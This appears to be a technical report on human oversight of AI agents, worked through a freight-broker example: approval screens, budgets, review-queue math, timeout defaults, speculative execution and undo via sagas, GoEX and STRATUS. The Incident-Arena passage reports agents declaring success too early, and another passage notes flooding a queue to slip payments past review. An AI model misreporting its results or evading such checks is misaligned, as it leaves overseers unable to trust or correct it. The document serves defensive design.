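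A system can tie an approval to one exact action by computing a *hash*, a short code that changes if any detail of the action changes. The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, uses a hash to tie a payment approval to one checkout. The freight gate could likewise tie an approval to one outbox entry and hold the entry if the hashes don't match.

The facts behind an approval can also change. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a company that blocks a vendor after someone has approved the vendor's invoice for payment. The invoice still has the same amount and payee, but the gate's final check before release should reject the old approval.

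The gate can still retry a timed-out payment under a single-use approval if it reuses the original idempotency key. A request with a new key needs a new approval, even if everything else matches.

### A bad screen and a good one

A bad approval screen for the freight order might read, "The agent wants to run `update_load` on load 48213 with status 'assigned'", and offer the buttons "Allow", "Always allow" and "Deny". This is accurate, but the dispatcher can't tell from it that the update will order a truck, release a driver, send a text and pay $400. Choosing "Always allow" would approve the same effects for every future load.

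*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. It found that 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on files, and that in 80, users had approved actions automatically.

A better screen would combine Hossain and colleagues' design with the suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* that prompts show what the user can recover:

| Part of the screen | What the dispatcher reads |
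|---|---|
| The original request | "Replace the late truck on load 48213. Pay the new carrier no more than $2,000." |
| What will happen | Book Larkin Trucking for $1,850. Pay it a $400 fuel advance, to the account ending in 0417. Release its driver. After the driver confirms leaving, text the receiver: "Your load will arrive at 4:00." |
| What can be taken back | The booking, for $150. The bank can't force the return of the $400. The driver's lost hours and the text can't be taken back. |
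| Evidence | The first carrier reported a delay at 1:42. Larkin's account matches the one on file. Each statement opens the record behind it. |
| What isn't known | Nobody has reached the first driver since 1:42. |
| Limits | Valid once, until 2:20. Any change cancels this approval. |

The buttons are "Approve this plan" and "Reject", with no option to approve future plans. The line about the first driver may be the most valuable, because it gives the dispatcher a reason to phone before paying for a second truck.

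Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the screen also creates a new risk, because a confident but wrong summary can mislead someone who would otherwise have checked the raw record. The gate should therefore fill in the screen from its own records, and some of the fake payments should have mistaken summaries.

### Budgets in place of single approvals

A budget is advance approval for a group of actions. In AP2, a "closed" approval covers one exact purchase, while an "open" one sets limits such as a total and the permitted payment methods. Waghmare and Sufi's replay included no budget for actions that can be undone at a known cost. Adding one might have reduced the number of prompts.

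A limit on each payment isn't enough. If the agent may pay advances of up to $500 without asking, forty wrong payments can cost $20,000. The budget also needs a total for a period. The most the broker can lose before noticing is then

maximum loss = budget per period × number of periods the error can reach

With a limit of $2,000 per calendar day and a review every seven days at noon, an error can continue across parts of eight calendar days and cost $16,000. Reviewing every day at noon cuts this to $4,000, because the time between reviews includes parts of two calendar days.

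The gate has to subtract each payment from the budget when the payment enters the outbox. If the gate waits until the bank confirms, five payments could each pass a check against the same remaining $500. In Besanson's simulation, slowing the agent after it exceeded a spending limit reduced the excess by 89.5% compared with a system that had rules but no such response. That works when some overspending is acceptable, but not when the broker can't get the money back.

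Budgets also allow small mistakes that a person might have stopped. In Yan's study, the overreaching actions included buying $12 of travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass. People asked to approve every action rejected each of these purchases about two-thirds of the time, but a $50 budget would have allowed both. Still, a broker may do better to lose $37 than to interrupt someone all day.

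Texts need a separate limit on how many the agent may send and to whom, because 500 wrong texts cost almost nothing to send. A booking should count at its full price as well as its $150 cancellation fee, since the broker owes the price if nobody notices the mistake in time to cancel.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must build these systems so that overseers can, where appropriate and proportionate, disregard, override or reverse an output. Overseers must also be able to interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop. The article mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, so an approval button that people press automatically is weak evidence of oversight.

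The EU AI Act's human oversight requirement covers only systems that the act classes as high-risk, and it doesn't require a person to approve every action. An agent that books replacement trucks probably isn't high-risk. An agent in the EU that assigns work to drivers according to their individual behavior could be, because Annex III, the act's list of high-risk uses, includes some systems for managing workers.

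The EU has postponed these obligations, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments are in force and the obligations will apply to Annex III systems from December 2, 2027. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, they will apply from August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

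The overseer can stop an irreversible action, such as an instant payment, only while it is still in the outbox.

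## Weighing the length of the hold against the cost of delay

Suppose Larkin Trucking keeps its offer to carry the load for $1,850 open for 15 minutes. If the plan waits in the outbox for 20 minutes, the broker loses the truck, and the hold may cause the missed pickup that the agent was trying to prevent. The broker therefore has to compare the cost of a mistake with the cost of a delay, and to do that, the broker first needs to know how long the checks take.

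### How long each check takes

Khan timed a gate that decides only whether an action may go ahead, and *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) timed one that also evaluates a set of policies. The other figures in the table come from studies of whole tasks and of human reviewers.

| Check | Typical time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gate on the same machine | 53 microseconds | One request and reply, in Khan's test |
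| Gate that saves each decision to disk | 7 to 11 milliseconds | The same, but able to survive a crash |
| Fixed policy rules | 2.24 milliseconds | Fatmi's gate with 256 policies |
| Second model | About 7 seconds | Average per model call in Chen and colleagues' tasks, including the tools' own time |
| Person | 16 to 39 seconds | Reading and deciding, in Hossain and colleagues' study, with no queue |

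The software checks add too little delay to matter for freight. Khan's check takes 53 microseconds, about 0.03% of a 200-millisecond payment request. In Fatmi's test, 95% of decisions took no more than 9.61 milliseconds, including the time to convert the request into a standard form and record the decision. Fatmi ran the test on a single computer, though. A rule that needs a fact from another company's server, such as whether a carrier's insurance is still valid, takes as long as that server takes to answer.

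Besanson assumes that a call to a strong model takes tens of seconds and advises against using one as a check, partly because it would double the time for each step. The seven-second estimate is shorter and comes from 45 tasks run without Cordon, which averaged 25.55 seconds each and made 162 model calls in total. Adding seven seconds per step would slow down a coding agent that takes hundreds of small steps, but it is less than 1% of a 15-minute offer. For the freight plan, a model reviewer's mistakes are a better reason not to rely on it than its slowness.

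Human review takes longer than the last row suggests. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had nothing else to do, but a dispatcher may be on the phone when the request arrives and may want to call the first driver before deciding. Besanson's simulation allows six minutes per case, which is a plausible assumption.

### What approvals added to whole tasks

Chen and colleagues ran their 45 risky workflows without Cordon and then with three ways of answering its approval requests:

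| How the run handled risks | Mean task time | Model calls | Approval requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Cordon | 25.55 s | 162 | 0 |
| Approved every risk | 31.35 s | 119 | 45 |
| Rejected every risk | 23.64 s | 125 | 36 |
| Mixed | 31.12 s | 127 | 40 |

Approving everything added 5.80 seconds to the average task, or 22.7%. When Chen and colleagues excluded the wait for approval, tasks under Cordon took about a quarter less time than the baseline. The approved tasks must therefore have taken about 19 seconds of work and 12 or 13 seconds of waiting, and most dispatchers would take longer than that to answer.

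Rejecting everything was faster than running without Cordon because a rejection ended the risky work before the agent reached its later steps. This doesn't explain why the approved runs also used fewer model calls. Stopping early was the right result in these workflows, but rejecting a good freight plan would also end the task sooner and leave the load without a truck.

### How long cases wait for a reviewer

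A reviewer who needs four minutes per case can handle 15 an hour, so two reviewers can handle 30. If 28 cases arrive in an average hour, the average case would wait 27 minutes before anyone looked at it, because cases arrive unevenly and the reviewers have almost no spare time to catch up.

Besanson uses a standard formula for such queues. Let *c* be the number of reviewers, *μ* the number of cases each can finish in an hour, and *λ* the number that arrive in an hour. The average wait is

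*W* = *P* / (*cμ* − *λ*)

where *P* is the probability that a new case finds every reviewer busy. With two reviewers, *P* = 2*ρ*² / (1 + *ρ*), where *ρ* = *λ* / (*cμ*) is the share of the time that each reviewer is busy.

At 20 cases an hour, *ρ* is 20/30, or 0.667, which makes *P* 0.533. The average wait is then 0.533 / (30 − 20) = 0.0533 hours, or 3.2 minutes. At 28 cases an hour, *ρ* rises to 0.933 and *P* to 0.901, and the average wait is 0.901 / (30 − 28) = 0.451 hours, or 27 minutes. A 40% increase in cases per hour therefore makes the average wait more than eight times as long.

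An average wait of 3.2 minutes looks safe for a 15-minute offer, but some cases wait much longer than the average. In this model, the probability that a case is still in the queue after a time *t* is

*P* × e^(−(*cμ* − *λ*)*t*)

The four-minute review comes on top of the wait, and some reviews take longer than four minutes. The last column of the table includes this time:

| Cases per hour | Reviewers | Average wait | Still in the queue after 15 minutes | Still undecided after 15 minutes |
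|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 3.2 min | 4% | 12% |
| 28 | 2 | 27 min | 55% | 63% |
| 28 | 3 | 1.4 min | 0.5% | 5% |

Even in the first row, about one offer in eight expires before the broker has an answer. Besanson's test for adequate staffing compares the average wait with the time during which the action can still be reversed. A held booking hasn't happened yet, so there is nothing to reverse, and the broker should instead compare the last column with the carrier's deadline.

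The model assumes that cases arrive independently and that review times vary widely around their average. A snowstorm that delays thirty trucks at once would make the queue much longer. But the formula also assumes that every case stays in the queue until a reviewer reaches it, so if the gate removes cases whose offers have expired, the remaining ones move up faster. The 55% is therefore not an exact forecast, but it is a sign that two reviewers are too few.

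Sending fewer cases to reviewers can help as much as hiring more of them. Besanson suggests telling the agent the rules in advance so that it proposes fewer actions that need review, though the gate still has to enforce those rules. If this halved the 28 cases to 14, two reviewers would have an average wait of 1.1 minutes, slightly shorter than with three reviewers and all 28 cases. The broker can also sort the queue by deadline, so that an offer with three minutes left goes ahead of one with two hours left.

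### When a hold is worth its cost

A hold pays for itself if it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs. Let *e* be the share of plans that are wrong, *s* the share of those that the review catches, *L* the loss the broker couldn't recover after release, and *C* the cost of the review and the delay. The broker should hold a plan if

*e* × *s* × *L* > *C*

The dollar amounts and rates in this example are invented. Suppose that 2% of plans are wrong, the review catches 70% of them, and a wrong plan costs $600: the $150 cancellation fee, the $400 advance and $50 of fuel. The hold then prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.70 × $600 = $8.40 per plan. If the review and delay cost $5 per plan, the hold is worthwhile. If only 0.5% of plans are wrong, the hold prevents an average loss of only $2.10 and isn't worthwhile. It breaks even when about 1.2% of plans are wrong.

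It is easy to overestimate the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch. In Anthropic's comparison, paid testers rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. At that rate, the freight review would prevent $1.63 of loss per plan but cost $5.

Reviewers also refuse some good plans. If each wrong refusal costs the broker $300 and reviewers refuse 1% of the good plans, that adds $2.94 to the average cost, for a total of $7.94. At 2%, the total is $10.88, which is more than the hold saves. Besanson's version of the calculation includes the cost of wrong refusals and shows how much the result depends on the stakes. In his example, missing a violation costs 100 times as much as blocking a valid action. Raising the share of wrong blocks from 1% to 5% is worthwhile if it reduces misses by more than 0.04 percentage points, before counting any extra reviews.

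The $5 depends on the queue. Suppose each reviewer earns $30 an hour, and replacing a truck after its offer expires costs $17 more on average. Using the share of cases still undecided after 15 minutes, the cost per plan is:

| Cases per hour | Reviewers | Reviewers' pay | Expired offers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | $3.00 | $1.99 | $4.99 |
| 28 | 2 | $2.14 | $10.71 | $12.85 |
| 28 | 3 | $3.21 | $0.85 | $4.07 |

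With two reviewers, the hold is worth its cost at 20 cases an hour but not at 28. Hiring the third reviewer adds about $1 per plan in pay and saves nearly $10 in expired offers.

An average error rate can also lead the broker to hold plans that aren't worth reviewing. Suppose a fifth of the plans involve new carriers and are wrong 8% of the time, while the rest are wrong 0.5% of the time. The average is still 2%, so under the rule the broker holds every plan, for a net gain of $3.40 per plan. But holding a new carrier's plan prevents $33.60 of loss, while holding any other plan prevents only $2.10. If the broker holds only the new carriers' plans, the net gain averaged over all plans rises to $5.72, even if each review still costs $5. The queue also falls from 20 cases an hour to four, which makes each review cheaper.

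The rule compares averages, so it works for losses the broker can absorb. If one wrong payment could bankrupt the company, the broker should hold all payments of that size, however rarely the agent gets them wrong.

### When nobody answers in time

Besanson's default is to refuse a request if nobody answers in time. In his example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a procurement manager before the system rejects it. A purchase from a new supplier can wait four hours, but the people who review these purchases work from nine to five. A request made at 6 p.m. would expire at 10 p.m., eleven hours before anyone is back, so the system refuses it.

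This is the default because approving unanswered requests would turn off the check whenever reviewers were busiest. It would also give anyone trying to get a bad payment through a reason to flood the queue. Fatmi's gate follows the same principle, and it refused or deferred the action in all 200 tests of timeouts and emergency stops.

If a gate refuses actions whenever something fails, an outage of the gate blocks legitimate work too, as Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) note in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*. Running several copies of the gate shortens such outages. When Khan shut down the lead copy of a three-copy gate, another took over within 1.9 seconds and still had the record of which actions had already gone out. The extra copies slow each decision, but with a simulated 10-millisecond network round trip, a decision took only 21.5 milliseconds.

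Refusing an action is safe only if the broker can still take it later. If a truck misses its pickup, the customer may lose a day's production, and a later approval can't recover it. Delay can also make a warning useless. If the agent writes a text telling a driver that ice has closed a bridge on the route, and the gate discards it because nobody approved it, the driver may reach the bridge without being warned. In Hawaii, people who received the false missile alert waited 38 minutes for the correction, and that delay did much of the harm.

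The broker should therefore choose the default for each kind of action by comparing the expected loss from releasing it unchecked with the expected loss from refusing it. If *e* is the probability that the action is wrong, the first is *e* times the loss from a wrong release, and the second is (1 − *e*) times the loss from refusing a good action. Suppose 2% of bookings are wrong, cancelling one costs $150, and a missed pickup costs $500. Releasing a booking costs $3 on average and refusing it costs $490, so the default should be to release. Now suppose an unknown carrier has a 10% chance of disappearing with a $400 advance, and paying later would cost only $20. Releasing the advance costs $40 on average and refusing it costs $18, so the default should be to refuse.

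| Held action | If nobody has answered by the deadline |
|---|---|
| Fuel advance to an unknown carrier | Refuse it, and pay after pickup |
| Booking with a low cancellation fee, close to the pickup time | Book it, if the price is within a limit set in advance |
| Driver release | Keep holding it, and phone a second dispatcher |
| New arrival time for the receiver | Send a prepared text saying that the load may be late, with a number to call |
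| Safety warning to a driver | Send it in wording that someone approved in advance |

The broker has to set these fallbacks in advance and keep them narrow. A flooded queue would trigger them just as it would trigger a rule to approve everything, so each use should count against a budget and alert someone.

The timer should start when the carrier makes its offer. If the agent spends four minutes preparing the plan and a 15-minute timer starts only when the case reaches the gate, the timer runs out four minutes after the offer expires. The gate should also call a second reviewer early enough to leave time to decide and send the booking before the deadline.

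### Preparing the approval in advance

If the broker identifies early what it may need to do, someone can review the plan before it becomes urgent. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) describes a system with this kind of advance review, in which an approval service reviews an exact action and signs a short-lived, single-use pass. Before the action runs, a local gate checks that it matches the pass and that the pass is unexpired and unused.

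Wang compared prepared approval with approval on demand in 4,800 file uploads to Microsoft's Azure cloud. The table shows how long the last step took before the upload could start, for all but the slowest 5% of uploads. It also shows the average time for the whole process, including preparation.

| Simultaneous requests | Last step, on demand | Last step, prepared | Whole process, on demand | Whole process, prepared |
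|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 ms | 11.4 ms | 0.05 s | 4.26 s |
| 8 | 45.4 ms | 10.3 ms | 0.13 s | 1.58 s |
| 32 | 334.0 ms | 9.8 ms | 0.48 s | 2.01 s |

Preparation shortened the last step but lengthened the whole process, because the system approved each batch of 160 uploads before starting any of them and most passes had to wait. The method therefore saves useful time only if the work would have had to wait anyway. Wang's approval service was a program with fixed rules, so preparation took only milliseconds off the last step. With human reviewers, it could take off minutes.

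For the freight order, a dispatcher could review a backup plan when the first truck starts to run late, before its driver reports that it will miss the pickup. But an approval for an exact booking at $1,850 doesn't cover the same truck at $1,875, and Larkin's offer lasts only 15 minutes. The broker would need a longer offer from the carrier, or an approval that sets a maximum price and leaves more of the decision to the agent.

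A longer hold also gives the facts behind a prepared approval more time to change. Wang tested several sets of rules on 1,360 requests that the rules were supposed to refuse. The complete set let none through. Without the check that the approval's facts were still current, 240 got through, and without the check that the action still matched the approval, 140 did. These counts show that neither check can replace the other, but they don't predict real failure rates, because Wang wrote the test cases. Wang also warns that two local records can match when both are out of date. If two offices keep separate lists of used passes, each could accept a copy of the same pass and book a truck.

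Reviewers spend time on unused plans too. If a review costs $3 in pay and the broker uses one backup plan in five, reviews cost $15 for each plan used, more than the $8.40 of loss that the review prevents. Preparing backup plans makes sense for the few loads that are already likely to go wrong.

### Working during the wait

While the booking waits for review, the agent can still prepare the later steps. It can look up the carrier's account details, check the receiver's dock hours and draft the text.

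The broker could also book the truck immediately and risk the $150 cancellation fee. If reviewers reject 3% of plans, the fees average $4.50 per plan. With two reviewers and 28 cases an hour, waiting for review costs $10.71 per plan in expired offers, so booking immediately is cheaper. At 20 cases an hour, waiting costs only $1.99 per plan, so the broker should wait.

*Speculative execution* means predicting what will happen next and starting work based on that prediction. If the prediction is right, the result is ready sooner. If it is wrong, the software discards the result. In *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (2025), a small, fast model predicts which tool the main model will call. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) describes predicting the tool's reply instead, so that the agent can continue before the real reply arrives.

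The system can safely throw the result away only if the guess has changed nothing outside it. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) therefore limits early work to model calls, read-only requests and page fetches. *AOSpec* (2026) also lets tools change things inside a sandbox but excludes any effect that it can't isolate. In *TomasuLLM* (2026), the effects of a guessed action stay hidden until the agent requests that action, and *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) holds back unsafe calls while the agent keeps reasoning. Under any of these rules, the freight agent could look things up and write drafts early, but it would have to wait to pay the carrier or text the receiver.

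Guessing a reply is riskier than guessing a call. The Auton design accepts a guess if the real reply is close enough in meaning. If the agent guesses that the carrier will accept at $1,850 and the carrier asks for $1,875, the replies are close in meaning, but the real price doesn't match the approval. The gate should require exact matches for prices, account numbers and times. The agent must never use a guessed booking number outside the draft.

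*Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (Liu and Kundu, 2026) reports the best measured time savings. A small model drafts a chain of actions and runs them on a copy of the environment. If the main model's next call matches the first action in the chain, the system accepts the remaining steps as well. This cut the time for a set of telecom support tasks by 18.59% compared with taking one step at a time, without changing overall accuracy. On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, it cut the time by 44.9%, but the agent completed slightly fewer tasks.

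When the system accepts the whole chain, the main model has chosen only the first step and the small model has chosen the rest, so a gate should treat each later step as a new proposal. The time saved is also small compared with the time human review takes. If the agent works for 30 seconds and an average case then spends 3.2 minutes in the queue and 4 minutes in review, cutting the agent's time by 18.59% saves less than six seconds out of nearly eight minutes.

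### Short fixed delays

For routine texts, the gate can wait two minutes and then send the message unless someone cancels it. This needs no reviewer, and if the agent writes a newer text during the wait, the gate can drop the old one. But the delay prevents only the errors that a person or program notices in time.

The broker can choose the length of the hold by checking how soon after sending someone noticed each error in past texts that staff had to correct. If they noticed a third of the errors within two minutes, a two-minute delay would have stopped those errors. Doubling the delay is worthwhile only if staff noticed many more errors in the third and fourth minutes. Errors that nobody noticed until the next day call for a review, because no reasonable delay would have helped.

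Short delays can also add up. If the gate holds each of the four freight steps for two minutes, and each step must wait for the previous one, the text to the receiver goes out at least eight minutes late.

### Reviewing a sample

The broker could hold a random 10% of plans for review and release the rest after the automatic checks. This would cut the queue from 28 cases an hour to about three, but would give up nine-tenths of the protection. If holding a plan is worth the delay, the broker would do better to hold every similar plan, provided it has enough reviewers. A sample is mainly useful for measuring the error rate used in the cost rule.

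That takes more cases than the broker might expect. If reviewers find four errors in 200 plans, the measured rate is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 5.0%. The break-even rate in the earlier example was 1.2%, so the broker still can't tell whether the hold is worthwhile. With 20 errors in 1,000 plans, the interval is about 1.3% to 3.1%, which is entirely above the break-even rate and justifies the hold. At 200 loads a day, a 10% sample takes 50 days to reach 1,000 plans. Since reviewers miss some errors, the true rate is probably higher than the measured one.

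A sample can also reveal a fault in the agent itself, but slowly. Suppose a software update makes the agent put the wrong account number in every payment. With a 10% sample and reviewers who catch 70% of errors, each bad payment has a 7% chance of exposing the fault. The broker would need 32 bad payments for a 90% chance of finding it, and at $400 each, $12,800 would already have gone to the wrong accounts.

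## Undoing an action after it has been released

Suppose a dispatcher approves the freight plan and all four actions go out. At 2:45, someone at the brokerage notices that the load is frozen food and that Larkin Trucking has sent a truck without refrigeration. Larkin has the booking and the $400, its driver is on the way to the pickup, and the receiver expects the load at 4:00. The outbox is empty, so the broker can only repair the result:

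1. Stop anything that could add to the damage.
2. Establish which actions took effect.
3. For each effect, choose between restoring the old state and compensating for the change.
4. Run the repairs in reverse order of dependency, so that each action is undone before the one it relied on.
5. Check the result.
6. Tell the people affected.

Some of this has to be done out of order. Larkin's driver is using up duty hours, so a dispatcher should phone Larkin before the second step is finished.

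### Stopping, and finding out what happened

Shutting down the agent doesn't stop everything it started. The gate may still be retrying a request that timed out, and automatic rules may still be reacting to the load's status. The broker should cancel the task at the gate, pause the rules for that load, and save a copy of the records before anyone starts correcting them.

A released action may have failed, so someone has to compare the gate's log with the records of the bank, the carrier and the messaging service. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes shortening this search by having each task carry an identifier into every system it touches, so that the orchestrator could find all of the task's changes. The orchestrator would then reverse them from snapshots where a system keeps old versions, and with compensating actions elsewhere. The paper notes that researchers have studied coordinated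 rollback for databases and for cloud applications, but not for the mix of files, databases and web services that one agent may change.

Effects are hardest to establish when they happened without a confirmation. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of agents' ability to recover, includes 12 workflows in which a change goes through but the acknowledgment never arrives. One involves an urgent page to an on-call worker through a service that can't recognize duplicates. Another involves a cross-border wire transfer, which the benchmark labels as compensable, although with a real bank that depends on whether the other side agrees to return the money.

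After a crash, Cordon, Chen and colleagues' transaction system for agents, can abort a task automatically if its records show that no command had started to run. If some commands had run, a person must review the task, because the records can't show how far the last one got.

### Sagas

Gray's travel agent needed a way to cancel a chain of bookings that had each already committed. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) worked out the rules for such chains in *SAGAS*, mainly to improve speed. A long transaction locks the records it uses, which makes other programs wait, and it is also more likely to end in a deadlock, where transactions block one another. They cite an analysis by Gray in which the frequency of deadlocks grows with the fourth power of a transaction's size, so doubling the size makes deadlocks 16 times as frequent.

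Their solution was to split the long transaction into smaller ones, T₁ to Tₙ, that each commit separately. The programmer supplies a compensating transaction Cᵢ for each Tᵢ. The system then guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

In the freight order, T₁ is the booking, T₂ the payment, T₃ the driver release and T₄ the text. If the driver release fails, *j* is 2, so the system first asks for the $400 back and then cancels the booking. It works in reverse order because later steps may rely on earlier ones. Larkin's staff need the booking number to find the payment, and they may not be able to use it once the booking is gone. The system can compensate steps that ran in parallel in any order.

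A compensating transaction reverses the effect of an earlier change without restoring the old value, so later changes by others are kept. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations and a saga adds one, making 41. Three other customers then book, making 44. The compensation subtracts one, leaving 43. Restoring the old count of 40 would make the airline lose track of the three later passengers.

When each step commits early, other programs, such as the broker's billing software, can act on unfinished work. Reversing a step may then mean aborting every transaction that used its result, which Korth calls *cascading aborts* in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*. A database can't abort transactions that have already committed, so the search for effects has to include them.

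Garcia-Molina and Salem also planned for crashes during recovery. The system logs each compensation's details when the original step finishes, and it logs its decision to abort before running the first compensation, so after a restart it can determine which compensations remain. It also needs a safe copy of the programs that perform them, since a log of old values can't cancel a booking. For the freight broker, this means writing and testing the cancellation program in advance, so nobody has to ask a model to write one during an emergency.

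A saga can also recover by going forward. With a *save-point*, a record of how far the saga got, the system can compensate for only the steps after that point and then try again. The broker does much the same when it phones a driver because the carrier's app is down.

The original scheme doesn't quite fit the frozen food case, because all four steps of the freight saga succeeded but the plan was wrong. Garcia-Molina and Salem let a programmer leave out the compensation for the last step if that step also completes the saga, since the system will never abort the saga after that. But an agent can complete every step and still have done the wrong thing, so the broker needs a compensation for the text too.

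### When a compensating step fails

A compensating program can have bugs, or it may need a file that no longer exists. Running it again will probably produce the same error. The saga is then stuck because the system can neither finish nor abandon the task.

Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest two remedies for a fault that stops a saga. The programmer can supply another way to reach the same result, or a person can correct the fault and let the saga continue. They admit that relying on a person isn't elegant, but call it practical. Other work can continue in the meantime because the saga holds no locks while it waits.

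The refund for the fuel advance could follow the same pattern. The broker first asks Larkin to return the money. If Larkin refuses and the contract allows it, the broker may be able to deduct the $400 from the next bill. If that also fails, the case goes to a named person with a deadline.

A recovery that needs several compensating actions will fail partway fairly often. Suppose, for illustration, that it needs four, and each works 95% of the time, independently of the others. All four would work only 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the time, so someone would have to finish about one recovery in five.

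Compensations have effects too, so the gate should give each one an idempotency key. Without the key, a retailer could pay the same refund twice, although cancelling a booking twice is usually harmless.

For some actions, no compensating transaction can be written. Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of a transaction that fires a missile. Letters and checks are easier, because the sender can post a second letter explaining the problem or ask the bank to stop payment on the check. Garcia-Molina and Salem also suggest designing tasks that retry a failed step instead of undoing earlier ones. Such a task needs no compensation as long as every step eventually succeeds. This suits a bank calculating interest on its own accounts, but it may not work for a broker booking a truck, because the carrier may have none available however often the broker asks.

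### GoEX and undo written by a model

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, April 2024) proposed undo as the main safeguard for AI actions. The paper argued that people find it hard to judge a model's code before it runs and much easier to judge the result. Its system therefore ran the action first and then let the user keep or reverse it. For actions with no undo, the system limited the possible damage by restricting which passwords and tokens the action could use.

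GoEX needed a way to reverse each action. It first looked for one in a table that paired actions with their reversals, and if it found none, it prompted the model to write one. It then recorded whether the reversal worked, so that the model would be wrong "at most once" about each kind of call. Developers who wanted a guarantee could fill in the table themselves and allow only the actions in it.

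GoEX let the user choose between two ways to undo a database change. With *reversal*, the change committed at once and the model wrote a command to undo it. Other users didn't have to wait, but the command might not work. With *versioning*, GoEX kept the database transaction open until the user accepted the change. This guaranteed that the change could be rolled back, but slowed performance.

Before relying on a reversal command, GoEX ran the action and its reversal in an isolated container. Copying the whole database would have taken too many resources, so the model wrote a minimal version for the test. This is a sensible way to catch obvious mistakes, but the same model wrote the action, the reversal and the test data, so one misunderstanding could affect all three. The test also misses problems caused by automatic rules in the real database, or by colleagues who change the data between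 the action and its reversal.

One mistake is acceptable when it affects a file with a saved copy, but a mistaken wire transfer could be expensive. GoEX gives deleting a Slack message as an example of an undo, but this doesn't help if someone has already read the message. In the later Atomix test, 400 of 500 unwanted messages still went out when the system relied only on compensation, which means undoing actions after release. This result supports undoing internal changes after release but holding messages before they are sent.

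### STRATUS and repairs that make things worse

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs failures in cloud services. One agent detects a failure, another diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair, and a fourth undoes the repair if it makes the service worse.

STRATUS gives each state *s* of the service a severity score:

μ(*s*) = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service promises + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

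Before a repair, STRATUS records the current state. It then runs up to 20 commands and compares the severity scores from before and after. It keeps the repair if the severity is the same or lower, and otherwise restores the recorded state. The weights in the score are positive numbers, and a complete crash has infinite severity.

In one of the paper's examples, a service starts with a score of 15, where higher is worse. The agent stops the program, which raises the score to 24, and installs a faulty version, which raises it to 30. STRATUS undoes both actions, returning the score to 15. In another example, moving work off a machine raises the score from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, and STRATUS keeps that repair. STRATUS judges the whole sequence instead of each command, so it allows repairs that have to make things worse temporarily.

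Each repair either ends with a score no worse than it began with or is undone, so the score between repairs can never exceed its starting value. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the service at a time, no repair is longer than the limit, and undo restores the earlier state exactly.

STRATUS makes the last assumption hold by rejecting any action it can't reverse or replacing it with one it can, for instance by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It saves the earlier state of everything it changes to a stack. To undo the changes, it restores these states, starting with the latest. This works well on Kubernetes, a common system for running cloud software. Kubernetes continually adjusts the running programs to match a written description, so restoring the old description is often enough. Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is still hard for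 data inside applications and for interactions with outside systems.

The STRATUS paper tested its system with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems from the AIOpsLab benchmark. It also removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed.

| System | Problems solved, of 13 | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 9 | 812 s | $0.88 |
| STRATUS, one attempt only | 2 | 73 s | $0.16 |
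| STRATUS, retries without undo | 3 | 1,222 s | $0.93 |
| Best other agent | 6 | 223 s | $0.21 |

Retrying from the state left by a failed attempt solved only one more problem than not retrying, while retrying from a restored state solved seven more. Undo therefore let the agent try several plans, as well as limiting the damage. With only 13 problems, the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is large.

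Results on a second benchmark, ITBench, are weaker evidence. STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems, compared with a 9.2% success rate for the benchmark's own agent. But in eight of the problems it exploited faults that vanished when it restarted the failing programs. As the paper says, restarting may not work on real faults that persist.

The guarantee also has two limits. Customers who try to use the service during the repair can still experience the peak of 30 in the example, even though the other agents don't see it. The severity score also includes only what STRATUS monitors. If a command deleted old invoices without triggering an alert, the score would stay the same and STRATUS would keep the change.

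Models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, but repair is still difficult. On *Incident-Arena* (2026), a set of 20 realistic tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%. Common failures included repairs that didn't last and agents that declared success too early. A check one minute after a repair would miss the repairs that don't last, so the broker should check again after the next scheduled job has run, and again the next day.

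### Restoring the old state and keeping later work

STRATUS locks out its other agents during a repair, so none of them can add work that an undo would destroy. A broker usually can't lock out its own staff. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when somebody changes a file after the agent does, using four small text files and three ways of undoing the agent's edit.

| After the agent's edit | Put back the whole old file | Restore only if the file hasn't changed since | Three-way merge |
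|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed the file | Restored it | Restored it | Restored it |
| A colleague changed another paragraph | Erased the colleague's work | Left the file alone | Removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's |
| A colleague changed the same line | Erased the colleague's work | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |

Each result was the same for all four files. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight cases where the colleague had made changes. A *three-way merge* compares the saved original with both the agent's version and the current one to separate the agent's changes from the colleague's. When both had changed the same line, the merge left the decision to a person.

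Let *S* be the saved state, *a* the agent's change and *b* the colleague's later change, so the file now contains *b*(*a*(*S*)). Restoring a snapshot gives *S*, but the broker needs to produce *b*(*S*), the file as it would be if only the colleague had edited it. If *b* corrected a sentence the agent wrote, *b*(*S*) may be meaningless, and no program can work out what the colleague would have written.

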